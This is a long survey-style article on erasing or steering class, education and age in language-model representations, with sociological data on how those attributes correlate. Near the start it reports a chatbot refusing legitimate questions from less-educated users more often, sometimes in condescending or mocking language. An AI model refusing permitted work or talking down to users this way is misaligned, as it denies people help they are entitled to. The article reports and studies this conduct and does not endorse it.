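# Removing or steering class, education and age in language models, and what their correlates leave behind

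## What it means to erase or steer an attribute with many values

People's age, education and social class affect how they write and what they ask about, and so affect the numbers that a large language model computes as it processes their text. Researchers can change these numbers so that nobody can read a given attribute from them any more, which is called concept erasure, or so that the model behaves as if the attribute had a value they chose, which is called steering. They developed most of these techniques on attributes with two values, typically gender recorded as male or female. Education, income, age and class have many values and are correlated with one another.

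One reason to intervene is that chatbots can treat less educated users worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models got fewer answers right when the biography described someone with little formal education than when there was no biography. Claude Opus also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% without a biography. The researchers reviewed the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those addressed to less educated users. In one, Claude declined because the terminology seemed too far from the user's life in a small village.

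Poole-Dayan and colleagues grant that the biographies may have exaggerated the effect. People seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot with a paragraph about their schooling. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that style alone is enough to shift medical, legal, benefits and salary advice. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) appended such questions to thousands of real chatbot conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the two most distant groups were about $360 apart on average, though individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. Education was among the attributes that mattered least. The effect found with biographies therefore applies to users whose status is stated outright, while the average effect in ordinary chat is real but small.

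### Representations, probes and directions

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, often thousands long, at every stage of its computation. Researchers call this list a representation, an activation or an embedding, depending on habit and on where in the model it sits. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Moving the point in a given direction means raising some of its numbers and lowering others. If the average point for texts by teenagers differs from the average point for texts by pensioners, the arrow from one to the other is a direction for age.

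Researchers test whether a representation holds an attribute by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the attribute from the representation. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status on three open models, using introductions in which simulated users either named their group or gave no such information. The probes reached perfect accuracy before the second half of the models' layers. When users named no group but mentioned hobbies or foods stereotypically associated with one, the models' internal representation of the user often shifted towards that group. Adapting answers to such unstated cues is called implicit personalization.

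A successful probe shows that the information is present in a model's representations, but not that the model uses it. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) gives an example from a tiny model trained to report the largest number so far in its input. A probe could read a number's value from its representation almost perfectly, yet the direction the probe relied on had little in common with the direction along which the model compared numbers. Erasing the probe's direction would have left most of the comparison mechanism intact.

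Erasing and steering often use the same direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest form of steering, which adds a direction multiplied by a strength to the model's activations while it runs. The direction is usually computed from averages. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) define it as the mean activation when a concept is present minus the mean when it is absent. Adding a multiple of this direction strengthens or weakens the concept. Subtracting the representation's component along the direction deletes the concept, and subtracting twice that component reflects the representation to the other side, which swaps the concept for its opposite. They prove that, for suitably standardized representations, the deletion is a special case of the eraser from *LEACE* (2023), a widely used linear method that makes the smallest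 change needed for erasure.

Steering and erasing an attribute use similar arithmetic but have different aims. Steering should make a representation fit a particular group of people, while erasure should make it fit anyone. Success at steering does not ensure success at erasure, which appears to be harder. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered three models towards the group a simulated user had named, the models' representations of the user mostly changed to match, even when stereotyped content in the conversation pointed to a different group. When they steered towards "no information", the models mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before in answers to questions that touched on the user's background.

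### Attributes with more than two values

Age and class are protected attributes, facts about a person that a decision is not supposed to depend on. Such attributes take several kinds of values, and the kind determines what erasing or steering the attribute could mean.

In most erasure experiments, gender has two values. Race has several unordered categories, such as Asian, Black, Hispanic and White in the 2025 experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues. Education levels have an order but no agreed spacing, since nobody can say whether the step from primary to secondary school is as large as the step from secondary school to a degree. Age in years and income in dollars are continuous. Researchers usually measure class by combining education, occupation and income, so two people can have the same overall standing with quite different combinations of the three.

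Researchers partly determine the shape of an attribute when they choose its categories. The same 2025 experiments divided age into four groups, one of which, "adult", covers everyone from 20 to 64. For socioeconomic status they used only high and low, dropping the middle category from TalkTuner, an earlier study that steered a chatbot's assumptions about its user. *The AI Gap* (2025) starts from the MacArthur scale, a ladder on which people rate their own social standing, and counts rungs 1 to 3 as low. These cuts make the experiments manageable, but Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* that earlier erasure methods needed categories, and that dividing a scale into categories often loses information. For example, an eraser fitted to "adult" and "older adult" isn't fitted to hide the difference between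 a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old.

### Why two-group methods do not carry over

With two groups, there is only one difference of averages to remove, but three levels of education can differ in more than one direction. Suppose that, on average, people who left school early sit on the left of a plane, graduates sit on the right, and people who stopped after secondary school sit halfway between them but higher up. An experimenter who compares only early leavers with graduates finds the left-right direction and removes it. The averages for those two groups now coincide, but the secondary-school average is still higher, so a probe can still distinguish the secondary-school group from the other two.

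Swapping has the same problem. A reflection turns early leavers into graduates and graduates into early leavers, but people in the middle have no opposite. Gaintseva and colleagues state that the swap assumes a concept that splits the whole dataset into those who have it and those who don't. Their own method, MidSteer, relaxes this assumption and moves examples from one named concept to another, which helps with a chosen pair of levels but does not provide a scale. The steering strength does not provide one either. Experimenters most commonly tune it by trying a fixed set of values and keeping the one whose outputs score best, which does not ensure that doubling the strength corresponds to doubling the income.

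When an attribute has only two values, a feature has no linear trend with it exactly when the feature's average is the same in both groups. With a continuous attribute such as age, the averages can differ even when there is no linear trend. For example, a turn of phrase that is common among the very young and the very old, but rare in between, may show no linear trend with age and still be strong evidence of the writer's age.

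How language models arrange ordered values is only partly known, and the evidence comes mostly from numbers and dates. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the years of the twentieth century in almost perfect order, but along a curve that bends through many dimensions. In their small model, Hindupur and colleagues found that one direction encoded the order of a thousand numbers, while the rest of the representation encoded each number's identity. Transplanting the rest of the representation from one number to another changed the reported identity at 92% of positions and disturbed the order at under 3%. If education were stored in the same way, "secondary school" would still be recognizable after the low-to-high direction was removed.

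Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied ordered quantities such as indentation and bracket depth in three language models. They found tidy one-dimensional curves where a single token reveals the value, and higher-dimensional or incoherent shapes where the model has to gather the value from across the text or extract it from meaning. A user's class is surely closer to the second case, so its values may not lie along a simple curve. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that in a 1.5-billion-parameter model each ordered concept has its own subspace, with no general direction for "more". A direction that works for income is therefore unlikely to work for education.

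Some values of an attribute can also affect a model more than others. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) added cues that implied an age without stating it to conversations that ended with a request for films. Cues that suggested a child changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while cues that suggested an adult changed those of only two. A model may well treat "adult" as its default and "child" as a departure from it, rather than represent age as an even scale.

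### What counts as erased

Whether an attribute is gone depends on which probes one tries. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) makes this precise by calling a representation guarded against a family of predictors if none of them does appreciably better than a guess that ignores the representation. Linear guardedness is guardedness against linear predictors, which can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the representation. *LEACE* proves that, for any number of categories, a representation is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average representation.

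Equal averages are a weak requirement. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example with four clusters of points, one in each quarter of a plane, where opposite quarters belong to the same group. The two groups can then have identical averages, and a linear probe fails to predict group membership. But a linear classifier with four possible outputs can identify a point's quarter, which reveals its group. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with two outputs cannot leak the attribute this way. A language model chooses its next word from a vocabulary of many thousands, so this proof does not apply to it.

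Nonlinear guardedness is a much stricter condition. It requires the representation and the attribute to be statistically independent, so that no predictor of any kind can beat a constant guess. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) aim for this with an encoder that removes the attribute and a decoder that rebuilds the original representation when given the attribute's value. Giving the decoder a different value steers the representation. Their guarantee assumes that everything worth keeping is already independent of the attribute, which is not true for class or age.

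### What can remain after an erasure

Even after an erasure passes its test, the attribute may remain in the representation in a form the test did not cover (residual signal). Other attributes may act as substitutes for the erased one (proxies). The model may also still respond differently to different groups, regardless of what any probe finds (an answer gap).

Residual signal is the best documented of these. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used nonlinear classifiers to partly recover the attribute from the output of earlier methods, even when the erasure had involved retraining the language model. Sometimes a linear probe is enough if the task label, the outcome that the representation is legitimately there to predict, is also known. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to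 representations of chest X-rays to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, with diagnosis as the task label. The averages for patients with and without a tube matched overall, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, because differences within the diagnosis groups had cancelled out the difference between the groups. He, Li and colleagues call this conditional leakage.

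*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) uses "proxy" to mean a feature or combination of features that targets a prohibited attribute, as occupation can for education. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes a proxy's capacity to reveal the attribute from its use in a prediction, and a feature can have that capacity without being used. A representation fully independent of the attribute could not contain a proxy, since reading the proxy would give information about the attribute. Proxies survive because most erasures stop well short of independence, or because the proxies are outside the representation. The task label can be one of these outside proxies. He and colleagues note that when a diagnosis and a chest tube tend to occur together, the diagnosis alone gives some information about the tube, and no change to the representation can prevent that.

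The remedies also differ, since residual signal calls for a stronger eraser, whereas someone has to decide whether a proxy should be removed at all. A model that gives careers advice, for example, presumably needs to know its user's occupation. Simai and colleagues observe that if other content is entangled with the attribute, erasing the attribute completely means losing some of that content.

An answer gap can arise without any hidden knowledge of the user. In their 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to guess people's education from their conversations, and it did no better than chance. The topic of conversation did predict the models' advice. The recommended salary went up after a chat about luxury travel and down after a chat about looking for a job. Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps to explain why they received slightly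 lower figures. The researchers call topic a proxy, but in a looser sense, since the gap can appear without the model inferring anyone's age, so erasing age would not obviously close it.

Erasure does change the answers in other settings. Yan and colleagues removed the direction associated with a demographic cue while the model generated film recommendations, and this often suppressed the cue's influence better than an instruction to ignore demographics. They could remove one attribute's influence and leave another's intact only for some models and attributes.

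## How education, occupation, income and age are correlated

How strongly education and income are correlated among people partly determines whether someone can remove education from a model's representations and leave income intact. Sociologists have measured this correlation since the 1960s. They still disagree about what class and status are, and each definition would give an engineer a different variable to remove.

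### What counts as social standing

In *Occupational Status, Education, and Social Mobility in the Meritocracy*, Hauser, Warren and colleagues (1996) treat socioeconomic status as shorthand for anything that places people by their capacity to produce or consume what their society values. Possible indicators include education, occupation, income, wealth, home appliances, boats and degrees from elite colleges. American sociologists mostly chose occupation. People can report their own past jobs and their parents' jobs fairly reliably, which is much harder with income.

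Jobs have no natural order, so somebody has to supply one. The sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan did so in 1961, starting from 45 occupations whose prestige Americans had rated in a 1947 survey. For each occupation he looked up the share of men who had finished high school and the share who earned at least $3,500 a year. A page of worked examples, UCLA's *Applied Regression Analysis by John Fox Chapter 7*, fits the same regression to Duncan's data:

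prestige = −6.1 + 0.55 × (% high-school graduates) + 0.60 × (% earning $3,500 or more)

Prestige here is the percentage of raters who called the occupation good or excellent. If half the men in an occupation had finished high school and 40% were above the income line, its predicted prestige is about 45. The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratings. Duncan used weights like these to score every occupation in the census, including those that nobody had rated. The resulting Socioeconomic Index became one of the most frequently used measures of occupational status, as Nakao and Treas note in their 1992 update, *The 1989 Socioeconomic Index of Occupations*.

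When the analysts at UCLA added job type (blue-collar, white-collar, or professional and managerial) to education and income, the share of variation in the ratings that they could explain rose to 91%. Compared with blue-collar jobs with the same education and income, raters put professional and managerial jobs about 17 points higher and the six white-collar jobs about 15 points lower.

Class schemes start from the type of job. The best known, by the British sociologist John Goldthorpe and colleagues, sorts people by their employment relations, meaning whether they employ others, work for themselves or work for an employer, and on what terms. A manager typically has a salary, some discretion and career prospects, while a manual worker is paid by the hour or by output and supervised more closely. *The Sources of Life Chances* (Kim, Tamborini and Sakamoto, 2018) uses a version with ten classes,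 including separate ones for farmers, small proprietors and supervisors of manual workers. Britain's official classification, the NS-SEC, follows the same principle. These classes can't all be ranked from highest to lowest, because there is no way to say in general whether, for example, a farmer ranks above or below a routine clerk.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described class in terms of three kinds of resources. Economic capital is money and property, and social capital is useful connections. Cultural capital includes credentials as well as the tastes, manners and ways of speaking that people pick up at home. People differ in how much capital they have and in how much of it is of each kind, so a university lecturer and the owner of a small firm might have similar totals but live quite differently. Of these definitions, Bourdieu's is probably the closest to the evidence available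 to a language model, since its input shows how people write but seldom includes their financial records.

Health researchers have mostly been more practical, using education, income and occupation as indicators of SES without settling what SES is. *Socioeconomic Status in Health Research* (Braveman, Cubbin and colleagues, 2005) found that most health studies that considered SES measured a single variable at a single time, often in very few categories, such as poor and not poor. European studies tend to use occupation, while American studies tend to use income or education. American occupational categories are a poor substitute for class because they group very different jobs together. The 2000 classification puts chief executives, town clerks and tenant farmers under management. Neplenbroek and colleagues took a similarly practical approach when they split status into high and low for their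 probes.

Researchers still disagree about how to define class. Weißflog, Grigoryan and Hofmann (2026), in *Social judgments at the intersection of class and gender across cultures*, contrast an older view, in which some groups own and control productive assets and others work for them, with the view that class is a culture people learn. They call the definitions contested but use "class", "status" and "SES" interchangeably, as most people do.

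### How strong the correlations are

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. The classic figures come from *The American Occupational Structure* (1967), in which Peter Blau and Duncan analysed a 1962 survey of about 20,700 American men. The table lists them alongside later figures.

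| Pair | Correlation | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and current occupation | 0.596 | US men, 1962 | Blau and Duncan |
| Education and first job | 0.538 | US men, 1962 | Blau and Duncan |
| Father's and son's education | 0.453 | US men, 1962 | Blau and Duncan |
| Father's occupation and son's education | 0.438 | US men, 1962 | Blau and Duncan |
| Father's and son's occupation | 0.405 | US men, 1962 | Blau and Duncan |
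| Father's education and son's occupation | 0.322 | US men, 1962 | Blau and Duncan |
| Two brothers' education | 0.62 to 0.70 | US men in nine birth cohorts, 1973 | Hauser and colleagues |
| Education and income | 0.41 | 380,552 US adults aged 18–64, 1989–1994 | Braveman and colleagues |
| Education and income | 0.48 | 255,896 US adults aged 18–74, 2004 | Braveman and colleagues |
| Education and income | 0.67 | 13,952 California mothers aged 25 and over, 1999–2004 | Braveman and colleagues |
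| Education and 20-year earnings | 0.43 | 6,066 US men, 1990–2009 | Kim and colleagues |
| Employment class and 20-year earnings | 0.42 | 6,066 US men, 1990–2009 | Kim and colleagues |

(The two figures for 20-year earnings are square roots of the share of variation explained, because education and class enter as categories.)

Most of these values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the pattern isn't limited to the United States. *A systematic review on the relationship between socioeconomic conditions and emotional disorder* (Chan, Marzuki and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys in which correlations among income, education and occupation ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 and were generally below 0.5. It borrows the example of a plumber who earns far more than an adjunct professor despite having far fewer years of schooling.

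Occupational averages hide such people because averaging over everyone in a job cancels most of the differences between individuals. Across Duncan's 45 occupations, the regression figures imply a correlation of about 0.72 between schooling and income, well above the 0.41 and 0.48 that Braveman and colleagues found in national samples of individual adults. Inferring users' incomes from the typical income of their occupations will therefore make schooling and income look more closely related than they are.

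The correlation between education and income can also vary by group. Among the California mothers it was 0.67 overall, but at most 0.59 within any single racial or ethnic group and 0.35 among Latina immigrants. Part of the overall correlation reflects differences between racial, ethnic and immigrant groups, because groups with less schooling on average also have lower incomes on average.

Parental background is harder to capture than the father–son correlations suggest. In Blau and Duncan's data, a father's education and occupation together accounted for 26% of the variation in a son's schooling. Brothers share much more than these two facts about their father, and Hauser and colleagues report that differences between families accounted for 62% to 70% of the variation in schooling after correction for reporting errors. A study of Wisconsin high-school graduates and their siblings gave lower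 figures, 46% for schooling and 38% for current occupation, but these still leave room for a good deal of family influence that the father's education and occupation miss.

These correlations also change over time. Hauser and colleagues measured how much a man's occupational status rose for each extra point of his father's status. For non-Black men aged 25 to 34, this increase fell from 0.45 points in 1962 to 0.37 in 1973. For Black men it grew from a very low level. In 1962 Black men mostly had low-status jobs whatever their fathers did, which Duncan described as a perverse form of equality of opportunity. As better jobs opened to some of them, their fathers' positions began to matter more.

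Kim and colleagues compared the indicators more recently, using a 1990 survey matched to twenty years of tax records. Among men, level of education explained 19% of the variation in 20-year earnings, and the ten employment classes explained 17%. A single year's earnings explained 43%, although many sociologists had assumed that occupation tracks long-term income better than one year's pay does. The indicators also overlapped. Education with field of study explained 20%, and adding class raised the total only to 26%, whereas two unrelated predictors would have reached about 38%. For women, every indicator explained less than it did for men, and occupation and class explained slightly more than education.

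### Equal education, unequal income

When two indicators are correlated across a population, groups with the same value on one can still differ systematically on the other. Braveman and colleagues compared family incomes at equal levels of schooling in a national survey from 1989 to 1994. Among adults with exactly twelve years of schooling, white families averaged $37,853, Mexican American families $30,945 and Black families $25,337. Black adults with some college had an average family income of $33,026, which was lower than that of white adults who had stopped after high school. The gap was narrower among adults with sixteen or more years of schooling, but Black families' incomes were still about 15% lower than white families'. Braveman and colleagues suggest unequal job opportunities and unequal school quality as explanations, but data on years of schooling alone can't distinguish between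 them.

Wealth differs far more between racial and ethnic groups than income does. In census figures for 2000 that leave out home equity, white households in the lowest fifth of incomes had a median net worth of $24,000, Hispanic households $500 and Black households $57. Some of those white households presumably belonged to retired people living on savings, but that cannot explain the gap in the top fifth, where the white median was $208,023 and the Black median $65,141. White households in the lowest fifth had about twice the wealth of Black households in the middle fifth.

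Such gaps affect what researchers conclude when they hold "SES" constant. Compared with white adults of the same age and sex, Mexican American adults had 44% higher odds of reporting fair or poor health at equal income, but 11% lower odds at equal years of schooling. For ten of 23 health measures, the choice of indicator would have changed the conclusion about racial or ethnic differences. Adjusting for education does not adjust for income, let alone wealth, and the difference this makes varies between groups.

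### How age enters

Age is related to education mainly through year of birth, because most people finish their schooling early in adulthood and later generations have stayed in school longer. According to US Census Bureau counts, about a quarter of adults over 25 had finished high school in 1940, and about nine in ten have today. Nakao and Treas had to account for this change when they updated Duncan's index. Duncan had counted the men in each occupation who had completed high school. To cover a similar share of the population in the 1980 census, Nakao and Treas had to count people with at least one year of college.

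The same level of schooling therefore means different things at different ages. An 85-year-old American who stopped after high school was fairly typical of their generation, while a 30-year-old who did so is in a minority. A person's schooling is also an unreliable guide to their family background. Braveman and colleagues found that half of the college-graduate women who gave birth in California in 2003 and 2004 had a parent with a college degree. The figure was 58% for white women, 34% for Black women and 20% for Latina women.

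Earnings, by contrast, change over a person's life. Kim and colleagues give the example of two accountants, aged 25 and 45, whose pay in a given year differs a lot although their long-term incomes may turn out similar. Earlier research they review found that one year's earnings are a fairly good guide to lifetime earnings if that year falls between a person's early thirties and mid-forties. Occupational status also changes over a person's career. In the American surveys of 1962 and 1973, Hauser and colleagues found that men's first jobs were on average hardly better than their fathers' jobs, and that most of the rise came between the first job and the one they held at 35 to 44.

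Older people tend to have less schooling than younger ones, while earnings rise with age for much of working life and usually drop at retirement. A linear correlation between age and income can miss most of this rise and fall. Adding schooling and income into a single score doesn't solve the problem, because a 28-year-old doctor in training and a 60-year-old shop manager may get the same score even though their standing will probably differ ten years later.

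Data from a single year cannot separate the effect of growing older from the effect of having been born earlier, because age then determines year of birth. Sociologists separate the two effects, imperfectly, by repeating surveys over decades. In text from one period, the "age" that erasure targets therefore includes a generation's schooling as well as its stage of life.

### Whether a composite is a cause or a sum

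Because the indicators overlap, researchers often combine them into one number. The *User Note on Composite Measure of Occupational Standing* from IPUMS, a large archive of census data, describes two ways to do this for occupations. One weights education and earnings by how well they predict prestige, as Duncan did, and the other weights them equally. In *A Standard International Socio-Economic Index of Occupational Status*, Ganzeboom, De Graaf and Treiman (1992) instead chose their weights by treating occupation as the link between a person's education and income.

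Studies disagree about how to weight education and income in the index. Duncan found them about equally important. Nakao and Treas found education more important in all eight equations they tried, and they trace part of the difference to Duncan's use of data on men only. The choice of weights hardly affects the ranking of occupations in general, since the versions of the index they compared correlated at 0.93 to 0.97. But it matters a great deal for comparing men with women. Hauser and colleagues point out that women's occupations tend to have more education and men's occupations higher earnings. Suppose a mostly female occupation scores 80 on education and 30 on earnings, and a mostly male one scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, both score 55. Doubling the weight on education puts the mostly female occupation ten points ahead, while doubling the weight on earnings instead puts the mostly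 male one ten points ahead.

Hauser and Warren (1997) made the fullest case against such indexes in *Socioeconomic indexes for occupations*. They built a new set for the 1990 census, then concluded that composites are "scientifically obsolete". Many common occupations, especially those that women hold, do not fit the usual relationship between prestige, education and earnings. Indexes weighted by prestige also give earnings too much weight. The educational level of people's occupations is mainly what persists between generations and within a career, and adding earnings makes that persistence harder to measure. "Obsolete" is perhaps too strong if one only needs a rough ranking of jobs. IPUMS still distributes the composites, with a warning about the debate, alongside separate measures of education, earnings and prestige.

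The dispute over weights reflects two views of what a composite is. On one view, SES is a hidden cause, an underlying standing that produces a person's schooling, job and pay, much as flu produces a fever and a cough. On the other, SES is only a sum that researchers define, so a pay rise increases someone's SES simply because pay is one of the things they add up.

The two readings have different consequences for deletion. Suppose that education, occupation and income each correlate at 0.45 with the other two. If a hidden cause produces all of this correlation, it must correlate at √0.45, or about 0.67, with each indicator, and so account for 45% of each one's variation. Deleting it would leave the three indicators uncorrelated, but the other 55% of the variation in education would remain and could still reveal a good deal about who went to university.

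If SES is instead the plain sum of the three indicators, measured on a common scale, the sum accounts for about 63% of the variation in each. Deleting it removes more of education than deleting the hidden cause would. Among people with the same total, anyone with more schooling must have a lower-status job or less money, and the leftover parts of the three indicators correlate at −0.5. In Bourdieu's terms, deleting the sum removes differences in the amount of capital but not in its mix, so the lecturer and the owner of the small firm, whose totals were equal to begin with, are as easy to tell apart as before.

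Blau and Duncan's figures allow a test of the hidden-cause reading. If one hidden status in fathers and another in sons produced every connection between the generations, two products would have to be equal. The first is the correlation between father's and son's education times the correlation between their occupations, or 0.453 × 0.405 = 0.18. The second is the correlation of father's education with son's occupation times that of father's occupation with son's education, or 0.322 × 0.438 = 0.14. With some 20,000 men, that gap is too large to be chance. Fathers and sons resemble each other in education, and in occupation, more closely than a single underlying status would allow.

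The indicators also differ in what they predict, which suggests that they are not only symptoms of one condition. Weißflog and colleagues cite research linking higher income to opposition to economic redistribution and more education to liberal political attitudes. In the 362 pandemic studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, financial strain predicted worse emotional health in 64% of the tests, while education had the expected effect in only 27%. Braveman and colleagues note that few composites for individuals or households have been validated, and that researchers can't tell from a composite which part of SES accounts for a result.

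SES therefore looks more like a sum of indicators than a single underlying quantity, at least in people. Anyone who wants to delete it has to decide which indicators count and how to weight them, or else deal with each indicator separately. A language model might still represent being educated, well paid and professional as one trait, but that has to be tested on the model because surveys of people can't show it.

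### What correlations of this size mean

If education and income both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions and correlate at 0.5, then in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one with more education will have the higher income about two times in three, compared with one time in two if the attributes were unrelated. Ranking people by education instead of income would therefore put about a third of all pairs in the wrong order. Braveman and colleagues also conclude from their own surveys that the correlations are not strong enough for either measure to replace the other.

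The attributes also cannot be treated as separate, because several moderate correlations add up. In Blau and Duncan's data, a man's current occupation accounts for 36% of the variation in his schooling. His current occupation, his first job, and his father's education and occupation together account for 48%, so hiding only his schooling would leave nearly half of its variation predictable from these four facts.

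## How class, education and age show in text and in models' answers

Researchers have measured how well people's writing predicts their class, education and age, and how much models' answers vary with these attributes. The results differ sharply between conversations researchers wrote and real conversations.

### Class in ordinary writing

Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, analysed the essays of about 60,000 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. Each applicant wrote four short essays, totalling about 1,400 words. To measure content, the researchers used an algorithm that found 70 topics by grouping words that tend to occur together, then calculated how much of each applicant's text belonged to each topic. To measure style, they counted 89 features such as commas, pronouns and long words.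 They used these measures to predict applicants' reported household income, and tested the predictions on applicants whose data they had not used to fit the model.

Topics accounted for 16% of the variation in income, style for 13%, and the two together for 17%. Scores on the SAT, the admissions test that critics have called a "wealth test", accounted for 12%. Individual features correlated only weakly with income. Applicants from richer families wrote more about seeking answers to big questions (0.28), while those from poorer families wrote more about tutoring programmes (−0.25) and managing their time (−0.23).

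Explaining 17% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41, the same correlation that Braveman and colleagues found between education and income among American adults in 1989–1994. A few pages of an applicant's writing therefore predict family income about as well as schooling predicts an adult's income. The predictions are accurate enough to describe a population but not to judge one person. If income and the predictions both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the predictions would rank the richer of two randomly chosen applicants higher about 63% of the time.

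The essays predicted SAT scores much better, accounting for 53% of the variation. Much of this link held among applicants with similar incomes. Topics alone explained about 40% of the variation in scores among middle-income applicants, and both topics and style explained 25% to 30% among the richest. Removing only household income from these essays would leave a lot of information about academic preparation.

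People write much less to a chatbot than to an admissions office, but their prompts still differ by class. *The AI Gap* draws on 6,482 real prompts from a survey of 1,000 people in Britain and the United States. People who placed themselves low on the social ladder wrote prompts averaging 27 words, compared with 18 for those who placed themselves high. Lower-class users also chose slightly more concrete words, scoring 2.66 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.57 for upper-class users.

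The topics differed more visibly. Lower-class users asked how to reduce their debts, while upper-class users asked how long to invest for. One person wanted to reheat takeaway wings, and another wanted a wine to go with tuna belly. Greetings and thanks to the chatbot appeared in 6.3% of lower-class prompts and 4.3% of upper-class ones. The study links them to lower status, but the difference was not statistically significant.

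A simple classifier that looked only at which words a prompt contained sorted prompts into lower, middle and upper class with a macro-averaged F1 of 39, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class. F1 combines the share of the classifier's guesses for a class that are right with the share of that class's prompts it finds, and the macro average gives each class equal weight. The researchers split the prompts at random, so if prompts by the same person ended up in both the training and test data, part of the score may come from recognizing individuals.

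### Clues planted in artificial conversations

Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a simulated user introduced themselves and then made six requests, such as asking where to get a certain drink or how to take up a certain hobby. The researchers filled the templates with either neutral items, such as bread and water, or items stereotypically associated with one group. Most of the 404 stereotyped items came from social-science articles. In some conversations, the user stated their group at the start but then mentioned items that contradicted it.

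They ran these conversations on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and used three methods to measure how each model represented the user. They applied their probes, trained on the introductions alone, to later points in the conversation. They also added "I think the socio-economic status of this user is" and compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible endings. Finally, they asked the model about the user's status, either directly or through questions whose answers should depend on it, such as whether to rent or buy a home.

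The table gives the results for socioeconomic status after all six requests, as percentages of conversations.

| Conversation and measure | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status stated, neutral items: probe reads it correctly | 99.8 | 99.0 | 92.2 |
| Status stated, neutral items: model names it when asked | 0.0 | 97.4 | 6.6 |
| Nothing stated, neutral items: probe reads "high" | 19.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
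| Nothing stated, high-status items: probe reads "high" | 66.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nothing stated, neutral items: probe reads "low" | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nothing stated, low-status items: probe reads "low" | 85.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "High" stated, low-status items: probe reads "high" | 83.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 |
| "Low" stated, high-status items: probe reads "low" | 90.3 | 94.0 | 49.5 |

The models kept the user's stated status in their representations almost perfectly, but only Llama reliably repeated it when asked. Gemma named it in 61% of conversations right after the introduction, but in none by the end. An auditor who only asked Gemma about the user's class would wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

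When users didn't state their class, class stereotypes had a strong effect on Gemma's probe and none on OLMo's or Llama's. With the added sentence, however, low-status items raised the share of conversations in which OLMo gave "low" a higher probability than "high" from 31% to 77%. Llama gave "low" the higher probability in every conversation, whatever the user's hobbies. Whether a model infers class from stereotypes therefore depends on both the model and the measure used.

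Stereotypes about teenagers raised the share of conversations that the age probe classified as "teenager" from zero to 42% for Gemma and 20% for Llama, but to less than 1% for OLMo. In neutral conversations, Gemma's probe always chose "child" and Llama's did so about 90% of the time. Neutral questions, such as one about bread, hardly suggest that the user is a child, so probes trained on introductions probably do not work well on later parts of a conversation.

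The researchers then corrected the models by steering them towards the stated group. They used the probe's weights for that group as the steering direction and added it in ten of the later layers, at a strength of 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were about a hundred times smaller.

This worked well when measured with the added sentence. Among conversations in which high-status users had talked about low-status things, Gemma gave "high" the greater probability in 79% before the correction and 100% after it. But its answers hardly changed. Even after the correction, Gemma mentioned the user's status in at most 0.2% of its answers to questions such as whether to rent or buy. The count covers only explicit mentions, so it misses subtler adjustments, such as Llama's tendency to suggest "budget-friendly" options to low-income users. Stronger corrections eventually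 ruined the text. In one example, a story about a man's hobby turned into a phrase about a successful son, repeated over and over.

Steering towards "no information" mostly failed. One reason may be that the supposedly neutral direction pushed answers about users towards high status, as it did in OLMo. After this intervention, OLMo gave "low" the higher probability in only 44% of the conversations with low-status items, down from 77%. In the conversations with high-status items, the share for "high" rose from 85% to 98%.

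### The same question in real conversations

Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) used conversations between real people and chatbots, along with what those people reported about themselves. One source, PRISM, contains 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries. These people chose their own topics, although the organizers asked many of them to discuss something controversial or related to their values. The other source, the Community Alignment Dataset, supplied 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States. About three-quarters of these began with one of 560 ready-made prompts.

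The researchers asked Kimi K2.6 to sort PRISM participants into low, middle and high education. It scored an F1 of 33.0, which here equals the percentage of correct guesses because every conversation counts equally. Random guessing would score 33.3, and always naming the most common level would score 59.7. Kimi probably did poorly because it often chose the middle level. For that to lower the score so much, most participants must have belonged to another level.

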